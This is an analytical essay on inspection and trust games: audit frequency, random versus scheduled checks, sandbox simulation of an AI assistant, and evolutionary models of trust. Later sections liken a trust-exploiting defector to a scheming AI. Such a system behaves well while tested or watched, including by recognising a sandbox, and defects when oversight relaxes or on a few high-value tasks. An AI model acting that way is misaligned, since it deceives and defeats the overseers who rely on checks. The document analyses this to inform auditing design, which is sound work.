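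A check may also flag an honest firm. Avenhaus and colleagues treat inspection as an extension of statistical testing, where a test that misses fewer real violations will often raise more false alarms. False alarms weaken deterrence because they punish cooperation as well as defection. Suppose a check has a d of 0.5 but also flags 10 percent of the honest jobs it covers, and the firm's loss is still 8. The buyer must then check about 48 percent of jobs instead of 40 percent, and an honest firm loses about 0.38 per job in undeserved penalties. Honest firms may raise their fees or leave. Announcing the procedure in advance is still useful. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, assume an inspector that does so and find that, under reasonable conditions, the inspectee follows the rules despite possible false alarms.

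### Random or scheduled checks

Checking 21 percent of jobs works only if the firm can't tell which jobs will be checked. If the buyer checked every fifth report, the firm would take its bribes on the other four. But many real inspections happen on known dates, and under some conditions that is the better policy.

Varas and colleagues model a regulator that pays to inspect a firm whose quality is either high or low. The firm's hidden effort makes high quality more likely, quality changes gradually, and the firm earns more when the public thinks well of it. Each inspection reveals the current quality to everyone. Effort today is rewarded at the next inspection, but its value fades during the wait, at a combined rate s, because the firm prefers money sooner and quality may change in the meantime. The firm makes full effort if, at every moment, the average of e^(−sT) over the possible waits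 T until the next inspection is at least a threshold z, which is higher when effort is more expensive.

Suppose s is 1 per year and z is 0.5. If the regulator inspects on fixed dates, the longest gap that maintains effort is ln 2, or 0.69 years, which means about 1.44 inspections a year. If it inspects at random, with the same chance every day, an average of one inspection a year is enough. Fixed dates require more inspections because the firm's incentive is weakest just after each one. The gap has to be short enough to motivate the firm then, which makes the incentive stronger than necessary as the next date approaches. Random inspections keep the incentive at the required level throughout.

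Scheduled reviews are better when the regulator mainly wants information, such as which schools are good, so that pupils can choose them. A random inspection might come a week after the last one, when little can have changed. Varas and colleagues conclude that random inspection is best when the regulator's only aim is to motivate the firm, and that fixed dates tend to be best when the firm needs little motivating and the information is valuable. They cite restaurant hygiene inspections as an example of random checks. Their example of scheduled checks is the aircraft inspections that American rules require after a set number of flight hours.

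When both aims matter, the best policy may start with a "holiday", a fixed period after each inspection without another. When it ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and puts the rest in a pool for random inspection. With the figures above and a three-month holiday, it would inspect 28 percent of firms as soon as the holiday ended and those in the pool at an average rate of once a year. That is about 1.04 inspections per firm per year, barely more than under the purely random policy.

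These results depend on what a check reveals. In the model of Varas and colleagues, an inspection reveals only the firm's present quality, so a firm that knows the date can neglect quality and restore it in time. In another economic model, a principal pays for checks on a long project, and a perfect check exposes any shirking since the project began. The agent loses the project if it fails a check. If shirking doesn't affect how long the project is likely to last, random and scheduled checks cost the same, because the agent cannot undo earlier shirking before a known date.

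In this model, the timing of checks matters when the agent's effort changes how long the project lasts. An entrepreneur who works hard may reach a breakthrough and finish early, while one who diverts the money keeps the project going. Here the investor should check at regular intervals. Spreading a check over earlier and later dates would raise its expected cost more than its deterrent effect, because the investor is more likely to have to pay for the early checks. At a nuclear plant, by contrast, a guard's neglect may end the job by causing an accident. A check a year away hardly deters a guard who may well have caused an accident by then, so the plant needs some chance of a check at every moment. In general, regular checks are best when effort speeds up success more than it delays disaster, and random checks are best in the reverse case.

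Imperfect checks favour wider spacing, because a second check the day after an agent passes one will probably give the same result. Regular checks can then be best even for maintenance work, unless neglect raises the risk of disaster a great deal. If it does, the principal should leave a gap after each check before random checking resumes. This gap resembles the holiday in the model of Varas and colleagues, but the reason for it is different.

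The buying agent loses little by announcing the date of a check if lapses leave a trace, as when it can reopen any of last quarter's vetting reports and the evidence behind them. If it can only watch the vetter at work on the day, it should arrive unannounced. Records are a safeguard only if the trustee can't alter them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which considers how outside evaluators might examine the leading AI developers, warns that a predictable schedule gives a developer time to curate documents or influence how its staff behave. It notes that nuclear, drug and food inspectors all make unannounced visits, and suggests combining methods, such as regular reviews for a baseline and extra ones after a material change in risk.

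Regular checks look better again if the trustee has to report its own lapses. In *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021), the principal does best by inspecting on a regular cycle and pausing while the agent admits to being out of compliance, because there is no point in paying to discover what the agent has already disclosed.

A trustor may also be able to choose how informative each check is. In *Dynamic Monitoring Design*, Wong (2022) finds that a principal who wants lasting effort should use rare, random signals of bad news, dismiss the agent when one arrives, and make the signals rarer and more precise over time. This decline in monitoring resembles growing trust, but it comes from the design of the incentives, since Wong models hidden effort rather than hidden character.

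### Checking by simulation

If the trustee is a computer program, the trustor may be able to check what it will do before relying on it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to run a copy of the other and see its move in advance.

In their main example, Alice is considering letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the assistant cooperates, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If Bobble has instructed it to defect, Alice loses her $100,000 and Bobble takes $150,000. Alice can also walk away, in which case neither gains or loses anything. Without simulation she walks away, because Bobble would probably defect. Bobble shares part of the source code so that Alice can hire a programmer, for $7,000, to run a copy of the assistant in a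 sandbox, an isolated test environment. She then trusts Bobble only if the copy cooperates.

One equilibrium of the new game works like the inspection game. Alice can trust Bobble blindly and risk $100,000, or pay $7,000 to simulate it first. She is indifferent between the two when Bobble defects 7 percent of the time. Bobble earns $25,000 by cooperating. If it defects, it earns $150,000 when Alice trusts it blindly and nothing when she simulates, so it is indifferent when she trusts it blindly one time in six. Alice therefore simulates five times in six. On average, she gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

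Cheaper simulation makes Bobble defect less often, while Alice simulates as often as before. If the price fell to $1,000, she would still simulate five times in six, and Bobble would defect only 1 percent of the time. Alice gets the whole benefit of the lower price, because Bobble's average gain stays at $25,000. With these payoffs, Alice would do better to walk away if simulation cost more than $20,000.

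Five in six is much higher than the 20 percent check rate in the inspection game because Bobble pays no penalty when Alice's programmer exposes it and only misses out on the $25,000. If Bobble also had to pay a $100,000 fine when exposed, Alice would need to simulate only half the time. She would also do better if she could commit to simulating slightly more than five times in six. Bobble would then always cooperate, and her average gain would rise from $16,250 to about $19,000.

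Simulation makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. In another equilibrium, Bobble mostly defects and Alice, expecting this, walks away without paying for a simulation. This bad equilibrium disappears if somebody subsidises simulation so heavily that Alice profits from running it. She then always simulates, and Bobble does best by cooperating. Bobble therefore has a reason to pay for Alice's checks, even though a lower price wouldn't raise its profit in the good equilibrium.

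Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can make both players better off in a broad class of trust games, where the only obstacle to cooperation is that one player can't trust the other. But if one player's gain is always the other's loss, only the simulating player benefits. If cooperation depends on one player being able to keep something private, simulation can leave both worse off.

The most fragile assumption is that the assistant can't tell it is in a sandbox, or can't act on that knowledge. If it sometimes recognises the test and behaves well until Alice hands over the money, simulation detects a planned defection only with some probability d below 1. Even if Alice simulates every time, a defecting Bobble then earns $150,000 × (1 − d) on average, which is less than $25,000 only when d is above five sixths. A simulation that exposes 80 percent of planned defections would therefore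 fail to deter Bobble, unless exposure also carried a penalty.

### A sampling rule for trustees that don't respond

The check rates so far depend on what the trustee stands to gain or lose. Another approach bases them on its record. Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, sets out such a rule within promise theory, a framework in which people and machines are agents that can make promises only about their own behaviour. The rule for how often to sample another agent's output is

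v = √(2(V_R − V_S − risk) / ρ)

Here v is the sampling rate, V_S is the trustor's estimate of how reliably the trustee delivers, and V_R is a benchmark the trustor takes from its own side of the exchange. "Risk" is the shortfall the trustor will accept, and ρ is a scaling constant. Burgess bases the formula on an analogy with physics, in which the gap in trustworthiness is potential energy and checking is movement, so the work of checking grows with the square of the sampling rate.

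Burgess leaves the units open, so this example uses invented numbers, with the benchmark set to 1, ρ set to 2, and v read as the share of jobs checked. The trustor checks a vetter rated 0.84 on 40 percent of its jobs, one rated 0.96 on 20 percent, and one rated 0.99 on 10 percent. If the trustor accepts a risk of 0.04, it stops checking the vetter rated 0.96. Burgess adds that agents differ in how much checking they can do. A battery-powered vehicle has to ration its checks more carefully than a program in a data centre.

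Some risk would remain even if every agent were honest. Burgess applies the signal-theory result that an observer must sample a signal at more than twice its highest frequency to reconstruct it completely. Agents that act at the same speed can't all sample one another at twice that speed, so they will sometimes miss what others do.

The rule takes the trustee's reliability as given. It has no term for what the trustee gains by defecting, what it loses if exposed, or how its behaviour changes when checks become rarer. This is reasonable for a faulty sensor or a careless but honest vetter, but not for a vetter that takes bribes. In the inspection game, a firm checked on 10 percent of its jobs gains 1 on average from each defection, however good its record. Burgess acknowledges that agents can game the feedback they receive, but doesn't build this into the rule.

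A trustor that worries about both error and dishonesty can calculate a checking rate for each and use the higher one. It would then still check slightly more than 20 percent of the jobs done by the vetter rated 0.99, because a good record does not change the size of the bribe.

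## Can trusting agents hold out against partners who cooperate until they are trusted?

A dishonest vetting firm can deliver clean reports until the buyer starts to check less, and take bribes from then on. In *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, Han, Perret and Powers (2020) modelled both the buyer's behaviour and the firm's as strategies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and asked which strategies would last in a population whose members copy whoever is doing well. They had chatbots and virtual sales agents in mind. A sales agent cooperates when it recommends products that match what the customer has told it, and defects when it steers her towards something more expensive.

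### The two strategies

The trust-based cooperator follows four rules:

1. Start by playing Tit-for-Tat, and pay the check cost c in every round to learn what the partner did.
2. Keep a trust level, which is the number of cooperative moves seen so far minus the number of defections.
3. Once the trust level reaches the trust threshold, θ, cooperate in every round and check the partner's move only with probability p.
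4. If a check reveals a defection, go back to Tit-for-Tat, with a check in every round, for the rest of the game.

The trust-based defector also starts by cooperating, giving up some payoff to check its partner's moves, and keeping the same count. When the count reaches θ, it stops checking and defects in every remaining round. Since both strategies begin by cooperating and use the same threshold, the defector starts defecting in the same round that the cooperator relaxes its checks. Against a partner that never cooperates, the defector never reaches its threshold and plays Tit-for-Tat to the end.

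Under the fourth rule, a trustor that has caught its partner defecting never skips a check again, but it resumes cooperating as soon as the partner does.

### What each strategy earns

Han and colleagues use T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, with 50 rounds on average, a threshold of 3, a check cost of 0.25 and a later check rate of 0.25. The table puts these values into the published payoff formulas. Its results and the worked examples that follow are calculations from the model, not findings of the papers.

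| Average payoff per round to | Against Always Cooperate | Against Always Defect | Against Tit-for-Tat | Against trust-based cooperator | Against trust-based defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.88 |
| Always Defect | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Tit-for-Tat | 0.75 | −0.27 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.21 |
| Trust-based cooperator | 0.93 | −0.27 | 0.93 | 0.93 | −0.25 |
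| Trust-based defector | 1.93 | −0.27 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

As before, two Tit-for-Tat players each spend 12.5 on checks over 50 rounds and earn 0.75 a round. Two trust-based cooperators each spend a total of 0.75 on checks in the first three rounds. In the other 47, they check one round in four and spend about 2.94. Each earns about 46.3 in total, or 0.93 a round, and spends roughly 70 percent less on checks than a Tit-for-Tat player.

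A trust-based defector facing a trust-based cooperator earns 0.75 in each of the first three rounds. It then earns 2 a round for an average of four rounds, until a check exposes it. After that it earns nothing. Its expected total is 2.25 + 8 = 10.25, or about 0.21 a round. A trust-based defector entering a population of trust-based cooperators earns much less than the cooperators earn with one another.

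The betrayed cooperator ends up with −12.5. It earned 2.25 before the betrayal and lost 4 during it. It lost the other 10.75 on checks in the 43 rounds after it discovered the betrayal, because a Tit-for-Tat player keeps checking even though its partner keeps defecting. If the trustor stopped both cooperating and checking after the discovery, its loss over the whole game would be 1.75. Most of the damage from a betrayal in this model therefore comes from continuing to check a partner the trustor already knows to be dishonest. A buyer that can change its vetting firm can avoid that loss.

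### How rare can the later checks become?

Over a game of r rounds, the trust-based defector's total against a trust-based cooperator is

θ(1 − c) + T × [1 − (1 − p)^(r − θ)] / p

The second term is the temptation payoff multiplied by the expected number of rounds before discovery, which is close to 1/p when the game is long. A trust-based cooperator that meets another earns r − θc − p(r − θ)c. With the values above, the defector's total exceeds the cooperator's once p drops below about 0.035, or one check in 29 rounds. At that rate the defector goes undiscovered for about half of the 47 rounds on average, and earns twice the ordinary reward in each of those rounds.

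This checking rate is far lower than the 20 percent that the buyer needed in the inspection game, because a defector who is discovered here loses a long run of future cooperation. It is the break-even rate for a lone defector. In a population split evenly between the two strategies, half of the cooperator's partners betray it, and the defector already does better when the checking rate falls below about 0.078, or one check in 13 rounds.

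The figure of 0.035 also depends on how the game ends. Han and colleagues describe a game that continues after each round with a fixed probability and lasts 50 rounds on average, but their formulas treat it as exactly 50 rounds long. If each round instead has a 2 percent chance of being the last, some relationships last for hundreds of rounds, and a defector forfeits those too. The break-even rate for a lone defector then falls to about 0.021, or one check in 48 rounds.

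### Which strategies last in a population

Payoffs in a single pairing do not settle which strategy spreads. Han and colleagues therefore use evolutionary game theory, which needs no assumption that agents calculate their best strategy. They model 100 agents who play the repeated game with one another. From time to time one agent compares its average payoff with another's and may copy that agent's strategy. If the other earns f_B and the first earns f_A, the probability of copying is

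1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A)))

The parameter β sets how strongly payoffs influence an agent's choice to copy another's strategy. At the default of 0.1, the influence is slight: a trust-based defector that earns 0.21 and compares itself with a trust-based cooperator earning 0.93 copies it only about 52 percent of the time. The higher payoff matters only over a great many comparisons, and a worse strategy can spread widely by chance.

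In the model, agents try strategies that nobody else is using so rarely that each new strategy either dies out or takes over completely before the next one appears. All agents therefore use the same strategy almost all the time, and the population switches when a new strategy takes over. Han and colleagues use the probability of each takeover to calculate the share of time the population spends on each strategy, which they call the strategy's frequency.

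With the default values, the trust-based cooperator is the most frequent strategy when a check costs between 0 and about 0.3. When checks are free, the population spends most of its time playing either this strategy or Tit-for-Tat, which protects itself just as well, since skipping checks saves nothing. As the cost rises, Tit-for-Tat quickly disappears, and at high costs Always Defect takes over. Even then, the population cooperates more when the two trust-based strategies are available than when agents can choose only among Always Cooperate, Always Defect and Tit-for-Tat. If payoffs had no influence, adding the trust-based strategies would reduce the share of time held by cooperative strategies from two thirds to three fifths, so the comparison has no built-in bias towards trust.

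At a check cost of 0.25, the takeover probabilities imply that the trust-based cooperator holds the population for about 40 percent of the time, Always Defect for 27, the trust-based defector for 17, Tit-for-Tat for 12 and Always Cooperate for 5. Without the trust-based strategies, Always Defect would hold it for about 67 percent of the time. The trust-based cooperator holds the population for longer than any other single strategy, but the two kinds of defector together hold it for slightly longer.

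In the same calculation, a single trust-based defector takes over a population of trust-based cooperators about once in 770 attempts, compared with once in 100 for a strategy with no advantage or disadvantage. A single unconditional cooperator succeeds about once in 71, because it earns the full 1 a round from partners who never defect and loses none of it to checking. But either kind of defector takes over a population of unconditional cooperators about once in ten or eleven attempts. A trusting population is therefore much less likely to be taken over directly by defectors who exploit trust than to be taken over first by cooperators who never check and then by defectors.

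#### The best amount of trust

Han and colleagues call 1/p, the average number of rounds between checks, the cooperator's trustfulness. Unless checks are free, the trust-based cooperator is most frequent at an intermediate level of trustfulness. If it checks more often, it wastes money checking honest partners. If it checks less often, dishonest partners exploit it for longer. When checks are free, the best rule is to check every round, which is Tit-for-Tat.

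The strategy that replaces overly trusting agents depends on the cost of checking. Tit-for-Tat dominates when the cost is low, the trust-based defector when it is intermediate, and Always Defect when it is high. If the cost is low but trustors rarely check, the population even cooperates less than it would without trust-based strategies, because defectors exploit the careless trustors, while Tit-for-Tat would have kept the defectors out.

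The trust threshold matters less. Han and colleagues repeated their analysis with thresholds of 5 and 10 and found the same patterns. The payoff formula explains part of this. At a check rate of 0.25, a defector collects about 8 between turning and discovery, whether its probation lasts three rounds or ten. The prospect of losing later cooperation deters it, and in a game of fixed length a longer probation leaves slightly less cooperation to lose. With a threshold of 10, the break-even check rate for a lone defector rises from 0.035 to about 0.041.

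Han and colleagues also predict that people will rely on trust more often with intelligent agents than with human partners, because the agents are less transparent and so cost more to check. Their results support this only up to a point. A higher check cost favours trust over Tit-for-Tat, but a cost well above 0.3 favours refusing to cooperate over both. Customers who could hardly ever check a sales agent might be unwilling to deal with it at all.

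#### High stakes and short relationships

To see whether people would trust a chatbot with a multi-million dollar transaction, Han and colleagues multiplied all the game's payoffs by a factor representing its importance and left the cost of checking unchanged. In games of 20 rounds, trust does best at intermediate stakes. When payoffs are a tenth of their usual size, checking costs too much relative to the gains from cooperation, and Always Defect is the most frequent strategy. The trust-based cooperator almost disappears when payoffs are multiplied by a thousand, and the trust-based defector dominates. In longer games, trust persists across a much wider range of stakes.

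Han and colleagues attribute the failure to how much the defector gains: it is sure of at least one very profitable round after winning its partner's trust, and a short game leaves too few rounds for reciprocity to offset that gain. However, under the payoff formulas, even in a game of 20 rounds, a defector among trust-based cooperators earns only about 0.55 of the mutual reward per round, while the cooperators earn almost all of it, so an established trusting population still has the advantage.

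Part of the collapse comes from the imitation rule. Multiplying payoffs by a thousand also multiplies the gaps that agents compare, so an agent that used to copy its better-paid neighbour 52 percent of the time now does so almost every time. A rare cooperator that loses its first round to a population of defectors no longer survives by chance long enough to find other cooperators. Once a trusting population has drifted into unconditional cooperation and been taken over by defectors, it is therefore very unlikely to recover. This is a fair model of a market in which everyone instantly copies the highest earner, but it is weaker evidence about a single buyer deciding whether to trust a single firm with a large order.

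### Games with less temptation

Not every joint task tempts the partners as strongly as the Prisoner's Dilemma does. Perret and colleagues extended the model to all symmetric games between two players with R = 1, P = 0, T between 0 and 2, and S between −1 and 1. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, two well-known games lie in this range:

- In Snowdrift, T > 1 > S > 0. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would rather the other did the shovelling, but would sooner shovel alone than stay stuck.
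- In the Stag Hunt, 1 > T > 0 > S. Two hunters can catch a stag only together. Neither gains by deserting a partner who stays, but a hunter who waits for a partner who has left goes hungry.

The Stag Hunt is a coordination problem. Each player needs assurance that the other will turn up, and has no reason to cheat a partner who does.

Perret and colleagues first looked at Tit-for-Tat on its own. When the check cost is zero, it is common in all three games. At a check cost of 0.25, it becomes much rarer in all of them and almost vanishes from many versions of the Stag Hunt. Yet cooperation falls least in that game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tit-for-Tat players do most of the cooperating, so cooperation falls when their numbers drop. In the Stag Hunt, a few of them are enough to get the population out of mutual defection, after which unconditional cooperators, who never check, take over.

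The trust-based cooperator is common in all three games over a wide range of checking costs. Always Cooperate is almost absent in the Prisoner's Dilemma but common in the other two games, where a population may therefore contain trust-based cooperators at some times and unconditional cooperators at others.

Adding the trust-based strategies raises cooperation mainly where the temptation to defect is high. It always helps in the Prisoner's Dilemma at the check costs that Perret and colleagues studied, does little in Snowdrift, and brings no apparent gain in the Stag Hunt when agents make no mistakes. If the temptation payoff T is 0.5, a defector among unconditional cooperators in a Stag Hunt earns 0.5 a round, while the cooperators earn 1 from each other. A cooperator that meets the defector also loses, but the others have no reason to copy the defector because it earns less than they do.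 Once unconditional cooperators are established, they earn the full reward with no check costs, so a trustor that still checks occasionally earns slightly less.

Perret and colleagues conclude from this that making checks easier should help cooperation more where partners are strongly tempted to cheat than where they mainly need to coordinate. For example, easy audits help much more between a buyer and a vetting firm that receives bribes than between two programs that only have to agree on a file format.

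### Why it helps to overlook some mistakes

So far, every agent has followed its strategy exactly. Perret and colleagues then add a small probability that each agent does the opposite of what it intended, so a cooperator sometimes defects by accident.

As the error rate rises, the trust-based cooperator becomes less frequent and Always Defect more frequent, though trust remains common even when 5 percent of moves are mistakes. Error rates of up to 10 percent don't reduce trust's benefit to cooperation in any of the three games, and they can increase it. The gain is largest in the Prisoner's Dilemma, at an error rate of about 2 to 3 percent. In the Stag Hunt, trust raises cooperation only when mistakes are possible.

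The reason is that a trustor doesn't retaliate against a mistake it never sees. After a slip, two Tit-for-Tat players take turns retaliating, and with the payoffs above each averages 0.5 a round instead of 1, before check costs. A trust-based cooperator that checks one round in four misses three slips in four. When it misses one, it earns −1 instead of 1 in that round but keeps cooperating, so no cycle of retaliation starts.

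Suppose each partner slips in 2 percent of rounds. Over the 47 rounds after trust begins, two trust-based cooperators have about a 62 percent chance that neither notices a slip, compared with about 15 percent for two Tit-for-Tat players, who notice every slip. Even when a trust-based cooperator catches a slip and retaliates, a partner that still trusts it will probably miss the retaliation and cooperate, and then both cooperate again.

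Checking less therefore has a second benefit besides saving effort, but it also makes real defectors harder to catch. Perret and colleagues compared checking trusted partners at a rate of 0.25 with a rate of 0.04, or one round in 25. The lower rate increased cooperation in Snowdrift and the Stag Hunt but reduced it in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs worked out earlier suggest that this is because a rate of 0.04 is just enough to make betrayal unprofitable for a lone defector, but too low once defectors make up half of the population.

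A trustor could forgive the first defection it finds, which would give it some of the tolerance while it kept checking. At a check rate of 0.25 and an error rate of 2 percent, two such trustors would have about a 95 percent chance of keeping their trust through the 47 rounds. A trust-based defector, the only kind of exploiter in the model, would have eight profitable rounds instead of four, but it would still earn only about 0.37 a round, far less than the 0.93 that cooperators earn.

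### A cheat that knows when to stop

The trust-based defector, which Han and colleagues designed to take advantage of trust, is a crude exploiter. It identifies the right moment to start defecting, but it keeps defecting after its partner has found it out, and so loses more than forty rounds of cooperation.

A vetting firm might instead wait until the buyer trusts it, take one bribe and then work honestly for good. In the round of the bribe it earns 2 instead of 1. With probability 0.25 the buyer catches it and defects in the next round, when the firm earns −1 instead of 1. That is an expected loss of 0.5, so the bribe leaves the firm 0.5 better off on average. After that, the buyer plays Tit-for-Tat with a firm that cooperates in every round, so both sides cooperate, but the buyer alone pays for the extra checks.

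With these payoffs, a single cheat is profitable whenever the check rate is below one half. The break-even rate of 0.035 applies only to a partner that never stops defecting. Neither paper tested a partner that cheats once and then reforms, though Perret and colleagues call more complex deceiving strategies an important next step. The finding that trust survives alongside a strategy built to exploit it holds for that strategy, but it doesn't extend to every partner that cooperates until it is trusted.

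The strategy is weak because it returns to Tit-for-Tat, which lets an offender restore cooperation by accepting one bad round. If the trustor instead never cooperated again after discovering a defection, a firm with 46 rounds left would risk losing cooperation in all of them for a gain of 1, and about one check in 46 rounds would deter the single bribe. But the trustor would respond to mistakes in the same way. With a check rate of 0.25 and an error rate of 2 percent, about 38 percent of honest pairs would detect an error and stop cooperating permanently. Forgiving the first defection would make allowance for accidents, but it would also let a cheat pass off one bribe as an accident and go unpunished.

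The problem is worse when rounds differ in value. The model gives every round in a game the same stakes, but a dishonest firm can save its one betrayal for a large order. If that order is worth three times an ordinary one, the firm gains 3 by cheating on it and loses at most 2 in the ordinary round that follows. It profits even if the buyer checks every report, because a check in this model reveals a defection only after it has harmed the buyer.

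### Missed defections, hidden thresholds and second chances

Both papers assume that a trustor that checks always learns the truth. If a check reveals a defection only with probability d, a betrayal lasts longer, 4/d rounds on average at a check rate of 0.25. What happens after the trustor discovers the betrayal matters more, because a trustor that has returned to Tit-for-Tat will take a missed defection for cooperation and cooperate in reply. At d = 0.5 the defector therefore still exploits its partner in half of the later rounds, and it averages about 1.15 a round over the whole game, more than an honest partner can earn. With the default payoffs, the trust-based defector overtakes the cooperators once checks miss more than about 38 percent of defections. Checking more often won't fix this, because the trustor is already checking every round when the damage occurs. It would do better to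 remember the defections it has found and give one clear discovery more weight than several clean checks.

The papers also assume that the defector knows the trustor's threshold exactly, which Han and colleagues call the worst case for cooperation. They point out that a real seller would have to spend resources to learn when its customers relax their monitoring, and that customers should avoid revealing this.

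Keeping the trust threshold secret doesn't make betrayal unprofitable, because the defector can wait longer before defecting. If it defects one round too early, the trustor is still checking every round and the defector's total is 3.5 instead of 10.25. If it waits for ten rounds to be safe, its total rises to 15.5, because it also earns from seven more rounds of cooperation. The trustor gains from the delay too, so a hidden threshold is still useful for extending the partner's cooperation.

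The threshold and the check rate are also fixed from the start. Perret and colleagues suggest letting both evolve to see what values a population settles on. The payoffs suggest that trustors would become less careful until defectors could profit again. Among partners who all cooperate, a trustor that checks one round in ten earns about 0.96, compared with 0.93 for one that checks one round in four, so the less careful trustor gets copied more often. The same drift lets unconditional cooperators replace trustors in the present model, but in larger steps. Neither paper has calculated whether it would end in a stable check rate or in cycles of carelessness and betrayal.

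Once lost, trust never returns in the model, however long the partner behaves well afterwards. The two may go on cooperating, but the trustor has to check in every round, which lowers its payoff. Perret and colleagues expect that letting trust recover could support more cooperation in the long run but could also invite exploiters who win trust back to abuse it again. They doubt that such exploiters would necessarily succeed, because an exploiter would have to cooperate for a long time before every new betrayal. Trustors might also respond by raising their threshold and checking more often.

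A long wait is a weaker deterrent than this suggests, because an exploiter rebuilding trust earns the same reward for mutual cooperation as an honest partner. If a single cheat has an expected gain of 0.5, a 30-round wait before the next one reduces how often the exploiter collects that gain but doesn't turn it into a loss. To do that, the trustor has to leave the exploiter worse off during the recovery, for instance by refusing to cooperate for several rounds or by demanding compensation. A buyer could take a firm back on probation at half its usual fee.

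Some of the model's remaining simplifications could favour either trusting agents or those who exploit them. The model assumes that any agent can meet any other and that checking reduces every agent's payoff by the same amount. Perret and colleagues note that AI agents might monitor with less effort than people do, and might also predict when a human partner is about to check less. They propose modelling such agents as a separate population whose members learn from each other but get their payoffs from interacting with people. An exploiter that could predict each person's trust threshold would come close to the perfectly informed defector that the present model assumes.

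### The comparison with scheming AI

Perret and colleagues suggest that their defector is like a scheming AI system, which appears to share its developers' goals during training but pursues different ones after deployment, when nobody watches it closely any more. On this reading, the developer or auditor is the trustor, the check cost is the cost of an audit, and the system defects when they relax their oversight.

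They offer this as a comparison and did not test it. Their model contains no language model, and its payoffs don't come from measurements of any AI system. They propose that later work take the payoffs from AI control experiments, in which one team designs safeguards and another tries to get a deliberately uncooperative model past them. That might help researchers find which auditing rules leave the least room for scheming.

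Several parts of the model would have to change. A trustor in the present game can only withhold cooperation, while a developer that catches a system misbehaving can retrain it or shut it down, which is a much heavier penalty if the system's goals give it something to lose. The trust-based defector also betrays its partner at the first opportunity and in every round after that. A capable system that wanted to avoid discovery would more plausibly behave well on nearly every task and defect on a few that mattered. The published strategies leave out this pattern, and it is the one that occasional checks are worst at deterring.

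## What happens when people check each other less, or more?

Han and colleagues designed the trust-based cooperator to check less once its partner has a good record, so its behavior isn't evidence of what people do. The models also assume that a trustee who wants to cheat pays attention to how often the trustor checks, and that a check never makes an honest trustee less honest. Economists and management researchers have tested these assumptions on people in laboratories and workplaces.

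### Paying to look

In *Trust, but verify?*, Goeschl and Jarke (2014) ran a trust game in which some trustors had to pay to find out what the trustee had done. The 152 participants, mostly students in Heidelberg, played twelve rounds in fixed, anonymous pairs. In each round the trustor could take a safe option, which gave both players 15 tokens, or invest. If she invested, the trustee could split the proceeds, which gave her 30 tokens and him 25, or keep them, which gave her 5 and him 50.

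One group of trustors learned the trustee's choice automatically. A second group could get this information free by asking, and a third group had to pay 5 tokens for it, one-third of what a trustor gained when the trustee was honest. Trustors who didn't ask learned nothing about that round until the game ended. Trustees in the second and third groups knew their trustor could check, but never learned whether she had.

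| | Automatic information | Free checks | Checks at 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 18 | 28 | 30 |
| Rounds in which the trustor invested | 63.9% | 69.4% | 70.6% |
| Investments that the trustor checked | All, automatically | 100% | 46.9% |
| Joint payoff per round, after check costs | 46.0 | 47.3 | 46.0 |

Goeschl and Jarke predicted that trustors would invest less when checks cost money, because a trustor who saves on checks is easy to exploit and a trustee whose honesty goes unseen gains no reputation from it. But the investment rate in the third group was, if anything, slightly higher. With so few pairs in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate fall. The price did affect how often trustors checked. The average trustor in that group invested in about eight and a half of the twelve rounds and checked four times, which cost her about 20 tokens. Checking every investment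 would have cost about 22 more.

When checking was free, trustors checked all 233 of their investments, including any in the last round, when the answer could no longer affect a decision. The philosopher Jon Elster had suggested that monitoring might clash with a trustor's feelings towards her partner, since it admits distrust. If so, some trustors should have declined to check even for free. In this experiment, people went without checking only when it had a price. But the trustees couldn't see the checks, so the trustors didn't have to worry about giving offence. *The social cost of gathering information for trust decisions* (Ma, Sanfey and Ma, 2020) addresses that worry.

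#### Do checks fall because trust has grown?

When checks cost 5 tokens, most trustors who invested in the first round also paid to check. The proportion then fell, and after the fifth round most investments went unchecked. Goeschl and Jarke see a parallel in brain-imaging work by King-Casas and colleagues, who found that trustors in a ten-round game seemed to have formed their view of their partner after about five rounds. Perret and colleagues compare the decline in checking to the behaviour of their trust-based cooperator. The overall amount of checking is also similar, since trustors in the experiment checked 47 percent of their investments, and a trust-based cooperator with a threshold of three rounds and a later check rate of one in four would check about 44 percent of twelve rounds if it met only honest partners.

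The match is suggestive, but nobody fitted those settings to the data, and growing trust isn't the only reason to check less as a game goes on. A check helps the trustor decide whether to invest again, so it becomes less useful as the number of remaining decisions falls from eleven after the first round to none after the last. Even a trustor whose opinion of her partner never changed would have a reason to buy fewer checks towards the end. If every round had the same chance of being the last, checks would not lose value in this way, and a fall in checking would be much better evidence of trust.

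An experiment by McEvily and colleagues, described by Goeschl and Jarke, provides some evidence that expectations matter. Participants played a series of one-shot games with strangers, so they could not use what they learned about one player in a later round. They could pay to avoid depending on the other player's decision, and they did so selectively, according to how much trust they expected. But this option was a form of insurance and gave them no information about what the other player had done.

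#### Why half the information was enough

Goeschl and Jarke (2017), in the journal version of their paper, ask whether economic relationships need feedback on trustworthiness. The payoffs suggest that they need some, but that a fairly low check rate can do much to keep trustees honest. For example, suppose a trustee cares only about tokens, and a trustor invests until she discovers that he has kept the proceeds, then never invests again. If she checks every round, he does best to stay honest until the last one, because if she caught him earlier he would lose 10 tokens in each remaining round before the last, as well as the chance to take 50 at the end.

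If the trustor checks a random 47 percent of rounds, the trustee does best to cheat in the last two. At 25 percent he does best to cheat in the last five, and at 10 percent, from the start. These figures come from a calculation rather than the experiment, and they assume that the trustee knows the check rate. The calculation also assumes a more naive trustor than those in the experiment, who seem to have anticipated the end of the game. In the group with automatic information, 78 percent of trustors invested in the first round and 22 percent in the last, with most of the drop in the final two rounds.

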